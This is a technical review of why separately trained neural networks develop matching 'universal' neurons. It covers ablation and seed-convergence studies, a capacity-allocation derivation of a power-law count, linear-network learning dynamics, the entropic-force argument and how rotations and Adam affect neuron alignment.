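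They also report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed very little. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because it would mean that deleting about 94% of the neurons in every MLP layer barely affected the network's predictions. Features in superposition would then hardly matter, and there would be no reason to expect features to compete for a limited number of neurons.

Nandan and colleagues don't make clear how many non-universal neurons they removed. In the method section they refer to "control (non-universal)" neurons, which could mean a sample about as large as the universal set. Removing 5% of the neurons, chosen from the less selective ones, might well have little effect. But in the results they describe removing all the non-universal neurons, including in their tests on individual layers. A replication should state how many neurons it removes and draw the control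 group from the same layers as the universal neurons, because the first layer matters so much. It should also try replacing activations with their averages, since setting a neuron to zero can push the network into a state it never normally enters.

Until then, a derivation shouldn't assume that non-universal neurons are unimportant. It is more plausible that universal neurons matter, but the measured size of their advantage depends on the same control group.

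### Neurons for rare words

Other work suggests that neurons continue to take on separate roles late in training. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, fixed each neuron in the last MLP layer of Pythia-410M at its average activation, one at a time, and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. They ranked the neurons by this effect. For about 11% of the neurons, the effect fell with rank as a power law. Another 1.7% ranked above these and formed a plateau, with larger effects than the power law would predict. The remaining 87% had very little influence.

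The plateau was absent at first, developed gradually, and was clearest late in training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes a similar plateau of around 1% of neurons for rare tokens and none for common ones. This fits the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, in which rare features took a long time to get their own neurons.

These neurons may not be the universal ones, although both groups make up a few per cent of the total. The ranking measures influence within one network and doesn't show whether another seed has the same neurons. A neuron can also affect the loss on many rare tokens without representing any one of them, for example by making the model less confident in general. Still, the result shows that a small group of neurons can separate from the rest well after training begins, so a theory of only the first steps could miss part of the process.

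### Agreement between seeds

Networks with different seeds don't become steadily more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of five seeds at each of the five PolyPythia sizes, using KL divergence. They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions are similar.
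2. From step 16 to 256 the predictions become much more alike, as every model learns how frequent each token is.
3. From step 256 to 2,000 they move apart again, as the models begin to use context in different ways.
4. After step 2,000 they slowly come back together. Larger models do so faster, and the smallest hardly do so at all.

The loss falls throughout, including the third phase. Two networks can therefore both get better at the task while becoming less similar.

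Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in agreement between the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The lack of a later recovery doesn't necessarily contradict Fehlauer and colleagues, since a small difference in probability can change which answer a model picks. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, measured which of two phrasings models prefer, such as "I gave him the ball" or "I gave the ball to him". Like Fehlauer and colleagues, he found that seeds of larger models agreed earlier and more closely.

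These results don't show when universal neurons appear, because models can have matching outputs without matching neurons. In the second phase the models agree because they all favour common tokens. A network can do that with a fixed preference for those tokens, even if none of its neurons detect anything in the input. Neurons that detect JavaScript or medical text require context, so they probably form after step 256. The third and fourth phases are therefore more interesting for a derivation. The boundary between them comes 1.4% of the way through Pythia's training, far earlier than the first checkpoint in the GPT-2 study.

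Agreement also depends on how common a token is. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds agree well on frequent tokens, but that their predictions on infrequent tokens end up further apart than they were before training, when the models agree only because they have learned nothing. After training, separate runs mostly share what is common in the data, and under the scaling law, larger models share more. A single mechanism might explain both. For instance, a feature might become shared only once a network has learned it well enough, and larger models might learn more of the rare features from the same text.

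If so, the scaling exponent could partly reflect how far each model has progressed in training. The Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens, but the larger ones learned more from them. Comparing models of different sizes at equal loss, as well as at equal numbers of tokens, would help separate the effect of size from that of training progress.

Development is more uniform at a coarser level. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by how they relate to a small model's attention heads, and the maps develop similarly across four seeds. Like similar predictions, similar maps don't show whether any individual neurons correspond across seeds.

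### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Counting universal neurons shows when a feature has its own neuron in both networks, but not whether the networks had already learned the feature across several neurons. To find that out, researchers use sparse dictionaries, which describe each of a network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction represents a possible feature and need not line up with any neuron.

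*Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that matching features between dictionaries trained separately on different checkpoints is prone to error, because the dictionaries number their features differently and learn partly different ones. The paper instead fits one dictionary to all checkpoints at once. Each feature gets a separate direction at every checkpoint, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature acts at that time. The dictionary describes the vectors that turn hidden states into token predictions, so it provides no direct evidence about MLP neurons.

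*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the same idea to the network's internal activations. It scores each feature from 0 to 1 by comparing the lengths of the feature's directions at different checkpoints. The score shows whether the feature belongs mainly to one checkpoint or to several.

Neurons are easier to follow in one respect, because each keeps its position in the network throughout a training run, so only the comparison between seeds requires matching. Combining the two methods could show whether networks learn a feature before assigning it to a neuron. If a shared dictionary found a JavaScript feature in two networks at step 5,000, and a matched pair of JavaScript neurons appeared only at step 50,000, the networks would have learned the feature long before assigning it to a neuron. If both appeared together, a derivation could treat learning a feature and assigning it to a neuron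 as a single process.

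## The capacity-allocation model, which predicts the scaling law without modelling training

Dravid and colleagues attribute the slow growth in the number of universal neurons to limited capacity. A network has many features to represent and can't keep them all separate, so it does best by giving each important feature its own neuron and letting the rest share. These dedicated neurons match across networks, unlike most neurons that mix features. Under suitable assumptions about how valuable each feature is and how much capacity it uses, the number of dedicated neurons follows a power law.

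Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) had already treated superposition in this way in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. Their central rule is that, at the best allocation, a little more capacity reduces the loss equally for every feature that has some capacity but less than the maximum. Dravid and colleagues apply a similar rule to single neurons.

### The value and the cost of a clean neuron

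The model treats a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of features plus noise. Let $z_r$ be the value of feature $r$, scaled to mean zero and variance one, and let $W_{jr}$ be its weight in neuron $j$. These weights describe what the neuron responds to and are not the trained weights of the network. If the features are uncorrelated, feature $r$ contributes $W_{jr}^2$ to the neuron's variance. Its isolation in that neuron is

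$$s_{jr} = \frac{W_{jr}^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_{k\neq r} W_{jk}^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a fixed noise floor. If a JavaScript feature contributes 3 units of variance to a neuron, while other features and noise contribute 1 unit in total, its isolation there is 3. The isolation score $s_r$ is the feature's highest isolation in any neuron.

A score above 1 means the feature contributes more variance than everything else in the neuron combined, so two features can't both score above 1 in the same neuron. Dravid and colleagues call a feature detectable if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$ greater than 1. Each detectable feature therefore has its own neuron, and the number of detectable features equals the number of neurons that have one.

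The value of isolation comes from asking how well one could infer the feature from that neuron alone. Dividing the activation by $W_{jr}$ gives $z_r$ plus noise with variance $1/s_r$. If the feature and the noise are both Gaussian (normally distributed), the remaining uncertainty about $z_r$ has variance $1/(1+s_r)$, and the neuron has supplied

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+s_r)$$

units of information. This is Shannon's formula for a noisy communication channel. A score of 3 supplies one bit, 15 supplies two and 63 supplies three, so each extra bit costs about four times as much isolation as the last.

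The cost comes from a limit on activation variance. Normalisation and standard initialisation keep the average variance per neuron roughly constant, so the model caps the total over $N$ neurons at $C_h N$, for some constant $C_h$. Interference can only lower a score, so $s_r$ is at most $W_{jr}^2/\sigma^2$ in the feature's best neuron. Adding up these bounds gives

$$\sum_r s_r \le \kappa N, \qquad \kappa = C_h/\sigma^2.$$

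Finally, the model ranks features by importance, which is how much a clean representation of each would reduce the loss. It assumes that the feature at rank $r$ has importance $w_r = C r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The best allocation maximises $\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r)$ within the budget.

### Solving for the count

Introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the value of one more unit of budget. Every feature with a positive score must give the same return on an extra unit of isolation:

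$$\frac{C r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \lambda.$$

So $1+s_r$ is proportional to importance. Let $r_0$ be the rank at which the score reaches zero. There $\lambda = C r_0^{-\beta}$, which gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for every feature beyond the cutoff. The optimum spends the whole budget, because more isolation always has some value. With rank as a continuous variable, the total of the scores up to the cutoff is an integral, and setting it equal to the budget gives

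$$\frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1 = \kappa N.$$

For large $N$ the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Features are detectable up to rank $r_\tau = r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, a fixed fraction of $r_0$, so their count also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The threshold $\tau$ changes only the constant factor, which agrees with the finding that looser top-$k$ matching raises the count but barely changes the exponent.

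The number of clean features grows sublinearly with the number of neurons because extending the cutoff $r_0$ means improving every feature already inside it. To double $r_0$, the network has to multiply $1+s_r$ by $2^\beta$ for each of those features. With $\beta = 2$, twice as many clean features need about four times as many neurons.

Dravid and colleagues also assume that the network represents more features than it has neurons. The count doesn't depend on this, since its derivation only needs more than $r_0$ features. The assumption matters for their claim that the remaining neurons have to hold a growing number of features with little or no isolation.

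### A worked case

With $\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, the budget equation becomes $(r_0-1)^2 = N$, so $r_0 = 1+\sqrt{N}$. The detectable features are those with rank up to $r_0/2$.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank $r_0$ | 101 | 1,001 |
| Detectable features | about 50 | about 500 |
| Share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Mean score of detectable features | 197 | 1,997 |
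| Median score of detectable features | about 15 | about 15 |
| Isolation of other features, per remaining neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

With a hundred times as many neurons, there are ten times as many detectable features, and their mean isolation is also about ten times higher. Summing over whole-number ranks instead of integrating gives 39 and 390 features, which is also a tenfold increase.

The model therefore predicts both the scaling law and the Neuron Polarization Effect, in which matched neurons become more selective with scale while others do not. But the median score stays the same. In terms of the detectability rank, the scores are

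$$s_r = (1+\tau)\left(\frac{r_\tau}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1,$$

so a feature halfway down the detectable list has the same score in a network of any size. As the older features become cleaner, new ones join at the threshold, and the share of detectable features above any fixed score hardly changes. The mean rises because a few features at the top become extremely clean.

This fits the language results better than the vision results, because a few extreme neurons could raise the mean kurtosis in language models. In the vision experiments, Dravid and colleagues found that the share of matched neurons labelled "monosemantic" rose. If that label corresponds to a fixed level of isolation, the capacity-allocation model predicts that the share stays flat. Reporting the median kurtosis alongside the mean would show whether typical matched neurons in language models also become more selective.

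### From isolation to matching

The experiments measure correlations between neurons, so the model needs a link between those and isolation scores. Suppose two networks have neurons for the same feature, with scores $s$ and $s'$. If the interference in one network is unrelated to the interference in the other, the correlation between the neurons is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}.$$

When the scores are equal, the correlation is $s/(1+s)$, so a score of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75. Dravid and colleagues justify the condition by assuming that each network mixes its less important features in random proportions. With many such features, two random mixtures are nearly uncorrelated. A threshold on isolation is then equivalent to a minimum correlation. The mutual-best-match rule has no such minimum, so the detectable features in the model correspond only roughly to the neurons in the experiments.

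They tested this link in a simulation. For networks of about 1,000 to 130,000 neurons and six values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3, they calculated the optimal scores and built two sets of artificial neurons with those scores. Both sets responded to the same features but had independent interference and noise. The counts from mutual matching grew as $N^{1/\beta}$. When they varied the budget, the number of inputs and the number of features, the exponents stayed within about 0.05 of the prediction, even with half as many features as neurons.

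This is good evidence that mutual matching can recover a population of clean neurons from noisy activations. It doesn't test the allocation, because Dravid and colleagues inserted the optimal scores by hand instead of training a network. The simulation assigns neurons to the $r_0$ features with positive scores, and $r_0$ already grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Any matching procedure that found a constant fraction of these features would recover that exponent.

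### How much depends on the logarithm

In the worked case with a million neurons, about 99% of the budget goes to features with scores above 99, for which two networks' neurons would already correlate at 0.99 or more. The single most important feature takes a little over 60% of the budget when ranks are whole numbers. The number of universal neurons grows slowly because the optimal allocation puts so much of the budget into further improving neurons that are already clean.

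If isolation is limited so that no feature can score above 99, perhaps because each neuron's variance is limited as well as the total, the number of detectable features grows in proportion to $N$. With the other values unchanged, the budget equation becomes approximately $N = 18\,r_0$. The count is then about $N/36$, or 28,000 detectable features in a million neurons instead of 500.

Scherlis and colleagues' model has a limit of this kind, since no feature can use more than one dimension. It gives important features a full dimension each, lets a middle group share dimensions and ignores the rest. How many share depends on kurtosis, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. At or below the Gaussian value of 3, no features share. With a kurtosis of 9 and importance falling as $r^{-2}$, their solution gives full dimensions to 7,500 features in a layer of 10,000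 neurons, and the next 7,500 features share the remaining 2,500 dimensions. In a layer of a million neurons, 750,000 features get full dimensions. The importance spectrum is the same as in the worked case, but the growth is linear. (These dimensions need not line up with neurons, because rotating the layer leaves this measure of capacity unchanged.)

The logarithm itself depends on the Gaussian assumption, which Dravid and colleagues make for tractability. A Gaussian variable can take any value, so a cleaner reading always supplies more information. But a property such as "this is JavaScript" is either present or absent, and learning it with certainty supplies at most one bit. The Gaussian formula already awards one bit at a score of 3 and continues to rise. Keeping the budget and the spectrum but changing what counts as value gives different laws:

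| Value of isolating a feature | Growth of the count when $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|
| Information about a Gaussian feature | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Reduction in squared error for a Gaussian feature | $N/\log N$ |
| Information about an on/off feature, all equally sparse | $N$ |

In the second row, the marginal value of isolation falls as $1/(1+s)^2$ instead of $1/(1+s)$. In the third row, it eventually falls exponentially, so the optimal allocation soon favors adding new features over further purifying the top ones. The sublinear exponent therefore depends on a continuing return on purity, which the model assumes. That return could be real, since features may be graded rather than on or off, and later layers may benefit from very clean inputs.

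### The importance spectrum

If the count grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, the measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply that $\beta$ is between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately, so the agreement so far comes from choosing a value of $\beta$ that fits. A real test would first estimate the importance spectrum and then use it to predict the count.

The power-law form in the capacity-allocation model is based on earlier theories of scaling, including *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). That theory divides a network's knowledge into discrete skills and assumes that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted the behaviour of language models into such skills and tentatively found that their frequency of use roughly follows a power law. However, a feature's importance depends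 on both how often it occurs and how much it helps prediction when it does.

Word statistics suggest a flatter spectrum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that measured token frequencies fall with an exponent near 1. With $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the allocation model predicts that the count grows with an exponent of about 0.9 over the range of the language models, well above the measured values. Token frequencies therefore can't simply stand in for importance, but the mismatch doesn't refute the model, because tokens are not the features that neurons represent.

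Dravid and colleagues also assume that the compared networks share approximately the same features in the same order of importance. This is a strong assumption when one vision model generates images and another matches images to captions, because a feature's importance depends on how much it reduces each model's loss. Since they assume the features are shared, they don't answer the first of the four questions, why different networks learn the same features at all.

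Small differences in how the two networks rank features would change only the constant, but differences that grow with rank would change the exponent. Suppose a fraction $r^{-\delta}$ of the features at rank $r$ are common to both networks. The count then grows as $N^{(1-\delta)/\beta}$. An exponent of 0.6 could come from a fully shared spectrum with $\beta = 1.67$, or from $\beta = 1.25$ and $\delta = 0.25$. Counts alone can't distinguish between these cases, but something like the second is plausible, since separately trained language models agree less about rare tokens than about common ones.

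### From scores to weights

The model leaves open whether training reaches the optimal allocation. Gradient ascent on the isolation scores themselves, kept within the budget, would reach it from any start, because the objective is concave in the scores (it curves downwards everywhere) and the budget is linear. But training adjusts weights, and the scores depend on those through ratios and through the choice of each feature's best neuron, so the objective need not be concave in the weights.

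A single neuron and two features are enough to show this. Let the features have importance 2 and 1, set the noise floor to 1, and fix the variance that they contribute together at 9. If the first contributes $a$ and the second $9-a$, the objective is

$$F(a) = 2\log\frac{10}{10-a} + \log\frac{10}{1+a}.$$

This function has its minimum at $a = 8/3$ and rises on both sides. Gradient ascent gives the whole neuron to the important feature and reaches a value of 4.6 if it starts anywhere above $8/3$. If it starts anywhere below, it gives the neuron to the less important feature and stops at 2.3. The allocation model instead predicts scores of 6.3 and 2.7, for a value of 5.3. No weights can produce these scores, because both exceed 1 and there is only one neuron.

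The example shows that we need a separate argument, about weights and starting points, to establish that training reaches the optimum. It doesn't show that real training gets stuck, because in a large network another neuron could represent the neglected feature. It also matters less in a large network that the budget is only an upper bound. If the network split its variance equally between the clean and crowded neurons, the effective budget would halve but the exponent would stay the same.

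The training loss may also differ from the allocation objective. The model scores each feature by its single best neuron, whereas the next layer receives weighted sums of all the neurons. In the earlier example of four neurons that each hold an equal mixture of four features, each feature scores only $1/3$ even without noise, yet the next layer can recover all four exactly. Separating the features into individual neurons would improve the allocation objective but would not change a loss that depends only on what the next layer can recover. A derivation therefore has to show that the training loss favours isolating features in single neurons, and that weight updates lead to the allocation it favours.

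Shi and colleagues draw the same distinction between a computed optimum and the result of training. They add that regularisation or noise can preserve the polysemantic neurons that random initial weights produce. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, a penalty on activations produced about as much monosemanticity as a negative starting bias. An allocation model can include the penalty in its objective because the penalty changes the loss, but it cannot represent the starting bias, which changes only the path that training takes.

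DINOv3, the exception to the scaling law, raises a similar difficulty. Its extra constraints keep some statistics of the intermediate representations close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this changes how features are organised among neurons. In their model, such a constraint could act only through $\beta$, $\kappa$ or $\tau$, but the model gives no way to predict which of these would change or by how much.

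*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from gradient descent. A student network learns to reproduce 1,024 features whose frequencies fall as $r^{-a}$. When the student has a separate dimension for each feature, the equations can be solved, and the student learns the features in order of rank, up to a rank that grows with training time $t$ as $t^{1/a}$. This resembles $N^{1/\beta}$, but the limit comes from training time, not the number of neurons. When the student has fewer dimensions than features, it learns all the features in parallel, and the loss falls roughly as $1/t$ in the middle of training. Chen and colleagues found that exponent by experiment and have no closed-form derivation. Their student compresses the features through a fixed random projection, so training can't change how the features share the coordinates of the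 compressed layer.

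## Why shared representations do not yet give shared neurons

The capacity-allocation model assumes that separately trained networks represent the same features. Theorists have derived this from gradient descent for linear networks, which have no activation functions. Such networks learn the same features in the same order, and under some conditions their hidden layers end up identical except for a rotation. But a rotation can change what every neuron in a layer responds to, so these results don't explain why individual neurons match.

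### The same features in the same order

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves for how the weights of a linear network with one hidden layer, $\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$, change during training. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two is more complicated because each matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix.

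Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. The data then affect training only through the correlations between inputs and outputs, which split into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength $s$ (a singular value of the correlation matrix). In their example, the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as moving or having petals. One mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

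Let $a$ be the strength of the connection from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and $b$ the strength of the connection from there to its output pattern. The network has learned the mode when $ab = s$. Under gradient flow,

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. The difference $a^2-b^2$ never changes, so if both strengths start near zero they stay nearly equal as they grow. Setting them equal and writing $u = ab$ gives

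$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $u$, then speeds up, and levels off as $u$ approaches $s$. The network is halfway to learning the mode at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

If $u_0$ is one millionth, a mode of strength 1 gets halfway at $6.9\tau$ and a mode of strength 4 at $1.9\tau$, 3.6 times sooner. This ratio approaches 4 as $u_0$ shrinks. Differences between random starts matter little, since making $u_0$ ten times larger only moves the weaker mode's halfway point to $5.8\tau$. All networks that start from small weights therefore learn strong modes before weak ones. This order depends on having two layers. With a single layer of weights, every mode approaches its target at the same rate and gets halfway at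 about $0.7\tau$.

The solution is exact only if each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. When training starts from small random weights, the modes compete at first, but Saxe and colleagues found nearly the same curves in simulations. A network with tanh activations followed similar curves on their task, though they expect this to depend on the problem. If there are more modes than hidden neurons, a layer of $N$ neurons ends up representing the $N$ strongest modes, because every other stopping point is unstable.

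For linear networks, this answers the question of why different networks learn the same features. It doesn't explain why single neurons would match. The full solution for the first matrix is

$$W_1 = R\sqrt{A}\,V^\top,$$

where $V$ contains the input patterns, $A$ contains the current strengths $u$ of the modes, and $R$ is approximately a rotation that depends on the random start. Each hidden neuron therefore responds to a random mixture of modes. In the 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues trained two networks on the same data from different small random weights. The neurons responded differently in the two networks, but the similarities between the hidden activations for different items were nearly identical. When training started from large random weights, even these similarities differed.

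### Finite steps and the entropic force

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, extend this kind of agreement to linear networks with different shapes and different views of the data. The hypothesis in the title is a conjecture that large models converge on similar representations even when they have different architectures or one sees images and the other text. Their networks compute

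$$f(x) = M_O W_D\cdots W_1 M_I x,$$

where training changes only the matrices $W_1$ to $W_D$. The fixed invertible matrices $M_I$ and $M_O$ stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in width, depth and fixed matrices, and each can see the inputs through its own invertible transformation. Both learn the same noisy linear target. The theorem concerns training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few random examples. If both networks reach the solution that SGD implicitly favours, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale.

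Most weights that minimise the loss don't have this property. In any network of this kind, one can multiply $W_i$ by an invertible matrix $T^{-1}$ and compensate by multiplying the next matrix by $T$:

$$W_{i+1}W_i = (W_{i+1}T)(T^{-1}W_i).$$

The output stays the same, but the hidden activations change from $h$ to $T^{-1}h$. If $T$ stretches some directions more than others, the distances between inputs in the hidden layer change. Two networks could therefore fit the data equally well but have very different hidden geometry.

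The finite size of training steps breaks the tie. Gradient flow adjusts its direction continuously, while a real step follows the gradient from its starting point all the way to the end. To a first approximation, the real steps behave like gradient flow on a slightly different loss. Ziyin and Chuang write this effective loss as

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, include weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and give a different factor for the gradient term:

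$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \gamma\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the amount of weight decay, and the last average is over batches, with $\nabla\ell$ now the gradient for a batch. Expanding a single step confirms the factor of one quarter. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow on $\ell$ differs from one real step by $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2\ell\,\nabla\ell$, and the extra term exactly cancels this difference. The theorem doesn't depend on the factor of one quarter, because it sets $\gamma$ to zero and lets $\eta$ approach zero. The extra term then only selects among weights that already minimise the original loss.

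The smallest possible network shows how this selection works. Let $\hat{y} = w_2w_1x$ and let the target be $y = x + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. Every point with $w_1w_2 = 1$ fits equally well, including $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 0.25)$. But individual examples still have nonzero gradients there, because no weights can predict the noise. These gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_1} = -2\epsilon w_2x, \qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_2} = -2\epsilon w_1x,$$

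so their average squared size is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 16 at $(4, 0.25)$. On the effective loss, training therefore drifts along the valley of perfect solutions towards $(1, 1)$. Ziyin and Chuang call this pull an entropic force, after forces in physics that the energy function alone doesn't explain.

The same trade-off applies to matrices. Stretching the hidden layer in some direction reduces the gradients for the weights on one side and increases them for the weights on the other. At the best stretch, the two balance in every direction. Because the noise is independent of the input, the balance condition reduces to

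$$\mathbb{E}[hh^\top] \propto \mathbb{E}[gg^\top],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden activations $h$. Together with the requirement to fit the target, this determines the matrices on both sides of the layer, apart from a rotation. A rotation leaves the total squared size of the gradients unchanged, so there is no force to select one rotation over another.

Weight decay also favours $(1, 1)$ in the small example, but the two effects differ when networks see the data differently. Suppose that two networks have to reproduce two independent features $x_1$ and $x_2$ of equal variance, with equal noise on both outputs. Network A sees the features as they are, and network B sees the second one multiplied by 4. Ignoring rotations, the balance conditions give these hidden layers:

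| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $x_1,\ x_2$ | $x_1,\ 4x_2$ |
| Hidden layer with the smallest gradients | $x_1,\ x_2$ | $1.71x_1,\ 1.71x_2$ |
| Hidden layer with the smallest weights | $x_1,\ x_2$ | $x_1,\ 2x_2$ |

Minimising gradients gives both networks the same representation apart from its scale. Minimising weights leaves a trace of how network B saw the data.

Two experiments give some evidence for the force. When Ziyin and colleagues reduced the learning rate partway through training an image classifier, its gradients grew, as expected if a high learning rate had been keeping them small. They also trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed images of handwritten digits. Every pair of layers became almost perfectly aligned, in both linear and tanh networks.

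However, the theorem describes the minimum of the effective loss and doesn't prove that SGD reaches it. Ziyin and Chuang suggest that a separate proof of convergence may be possible. The drift is also slow, so a network could fit its data long before it reached the shared representation. Each step moves the weights along the valley by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, so halving the learning rate means about four times as many steps for the same drift.

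### How the agreement can fail

Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the perfect agreement, and mention a seventh in a footnote:

- Weight decay favours balanced weights over balanced gradients, as in the example above.
- Pure gradient flow has no entropic force. It preserves the difference $W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1} - W_iW_i^\top$, so the result depends on the starting weights.
- Transforming the outputs differently for the two networks changes their hidden layers, even though transforming the inputs does not.
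- A network may stop at a saddle point, where it has learned only some of the modes.
- Each network's data may contain features that the other's data lack.
- The shared solution may lie where the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate, so training can't settle there.
- Prediction errors may depend on the input, whereas the proof needs them to be independent of it.

The results of Saxe and colleagues are consistent with the second item, even though they used gradient flow and found matching similarities. Their networks started from very small weights, so the preserved difference was close to zero in both. That is enough for two networks to have matching similarities when they receive the same inputs, but not when their inputs represent the same data differently.

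Language models violate several of these conditions. Training commonly uses weight decay, and prediction errors depend strongly on the input, because the next token is almost certain in some contexts and hard to predict in others. Perfect agreement is therefore a limiting case. Ziyin and Chuang note that a standard alignment score, which equals 1 for perfect agreement, is around 0.2 for real models.

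### What a rotation does to neurons

Even perfect agreement of this kind wouldn't produce universal neurons. Suppose that network A has one neuron for each of two independent features, and that network B has the same hidden layer rotated by 45 degrees:

$$\text{A: } (x_1,\ x_2), \qquad \text{B: } \left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

An input with only the first feature gives $(1, 0)$ in A and $(0.71, 0.71)$ in B. An input with only the second gives $(0, 1)$ in A and $(-0.71, 0.71)$ in B. These two inputs are 1.41 apart in both networks, and all other distances also match, so the networks are identical under any measure based on distances. But each neuron in A responds to one feature, while each neuron in B responds equally strongly to both.

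With only two neurons, the correlations between the networks are 0.71 in absolute value. In larger layers, they are close to zero. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. If two layers of that size differed only by a random rotation, and the neurons within each were uncorrelated and equally variable, a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other layer would typically be below 0.06. Two networks could therefore have a perfect alignment score and no universal neurons.

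Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that many different sets of neuron responses can produce the same geometry. They propose a measure that ignores the order of neurons but is sensitive to rotations, and that can compare layers of different sizes. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem in neuroscience in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, because popular methods for comparing brain recordings disregard the responses of individual neurons.

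Neurons in real networks match more closely than they would if the networks agreed only up to a random rotation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by subtracting each neuron's correlation with randomly rotated neurons from its correlation with the actual ones. Under a random rotation, this excess would be about zero, but 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium had an excess above 0.5. Something in training must therefore single out the coordinate axes, at least for these neurons. The share of universal neurons is low, but the others aren't necessarily arranged at random, since many could have a smaller excess.

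An activation function that acts on each neuron separately could single out the axes, as could an optimiser that treats each parameter separately or a penalty that depends on the coordinates. For example, a penalty on the sum of absolute activations is 1 for $(1, 0)$ but 1.41 for $(0.71, 0.71)$. Ordinary weight decay on a linear network, by contrast, gives the same penalty before and after a rotation.

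### Adam and the hidden state

Most large language models train with Adam or a close variant, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. Leaving out some small corrections, its update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for parameter $i$, and $v_i$ is a running average of its square. If the gradient for two parameters is always $(3, 1)$, gradient descent changes the first three times as much as the second, but Adam changes both equally. Now rotate the coordinates so that this gradient lies along one axis. Adam then moves exactly along the gradient, as gradient descent does. The path that Adam takes therefore depends on the choice of axes.

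The entropic theory doesn't determine the rotation of a linear network's hidden layer, because its penalty on gradients treats all parameters alike. Ziyin and colleagues note that an optimiser such as Adam, which in effect has a different learning rate for each parameter, would break this rotational symmetry too. They don't work out which rotation Adam would favour.

Researchers have studied Adam's effect on the hidden state, the vector that passes between a transformer's blocks. Every layer reads and writes this vector through a matrix, and no activation function acts on its coordinates directly. Rotating the hidden state and adjusting the matrices to match would therefore leave the model's output unchanged, apart from a small effect of normalisation. Yet a few of the coordinates take extremely large values.

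Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. Typically, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a layer had such outliers. To measure alignment with the axes, they computed the kurtosis of the hidden state's coordinates for each token. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features point in random directions. It was far above 3 in the original hidden state, but not after they rotated the hidden state at random.

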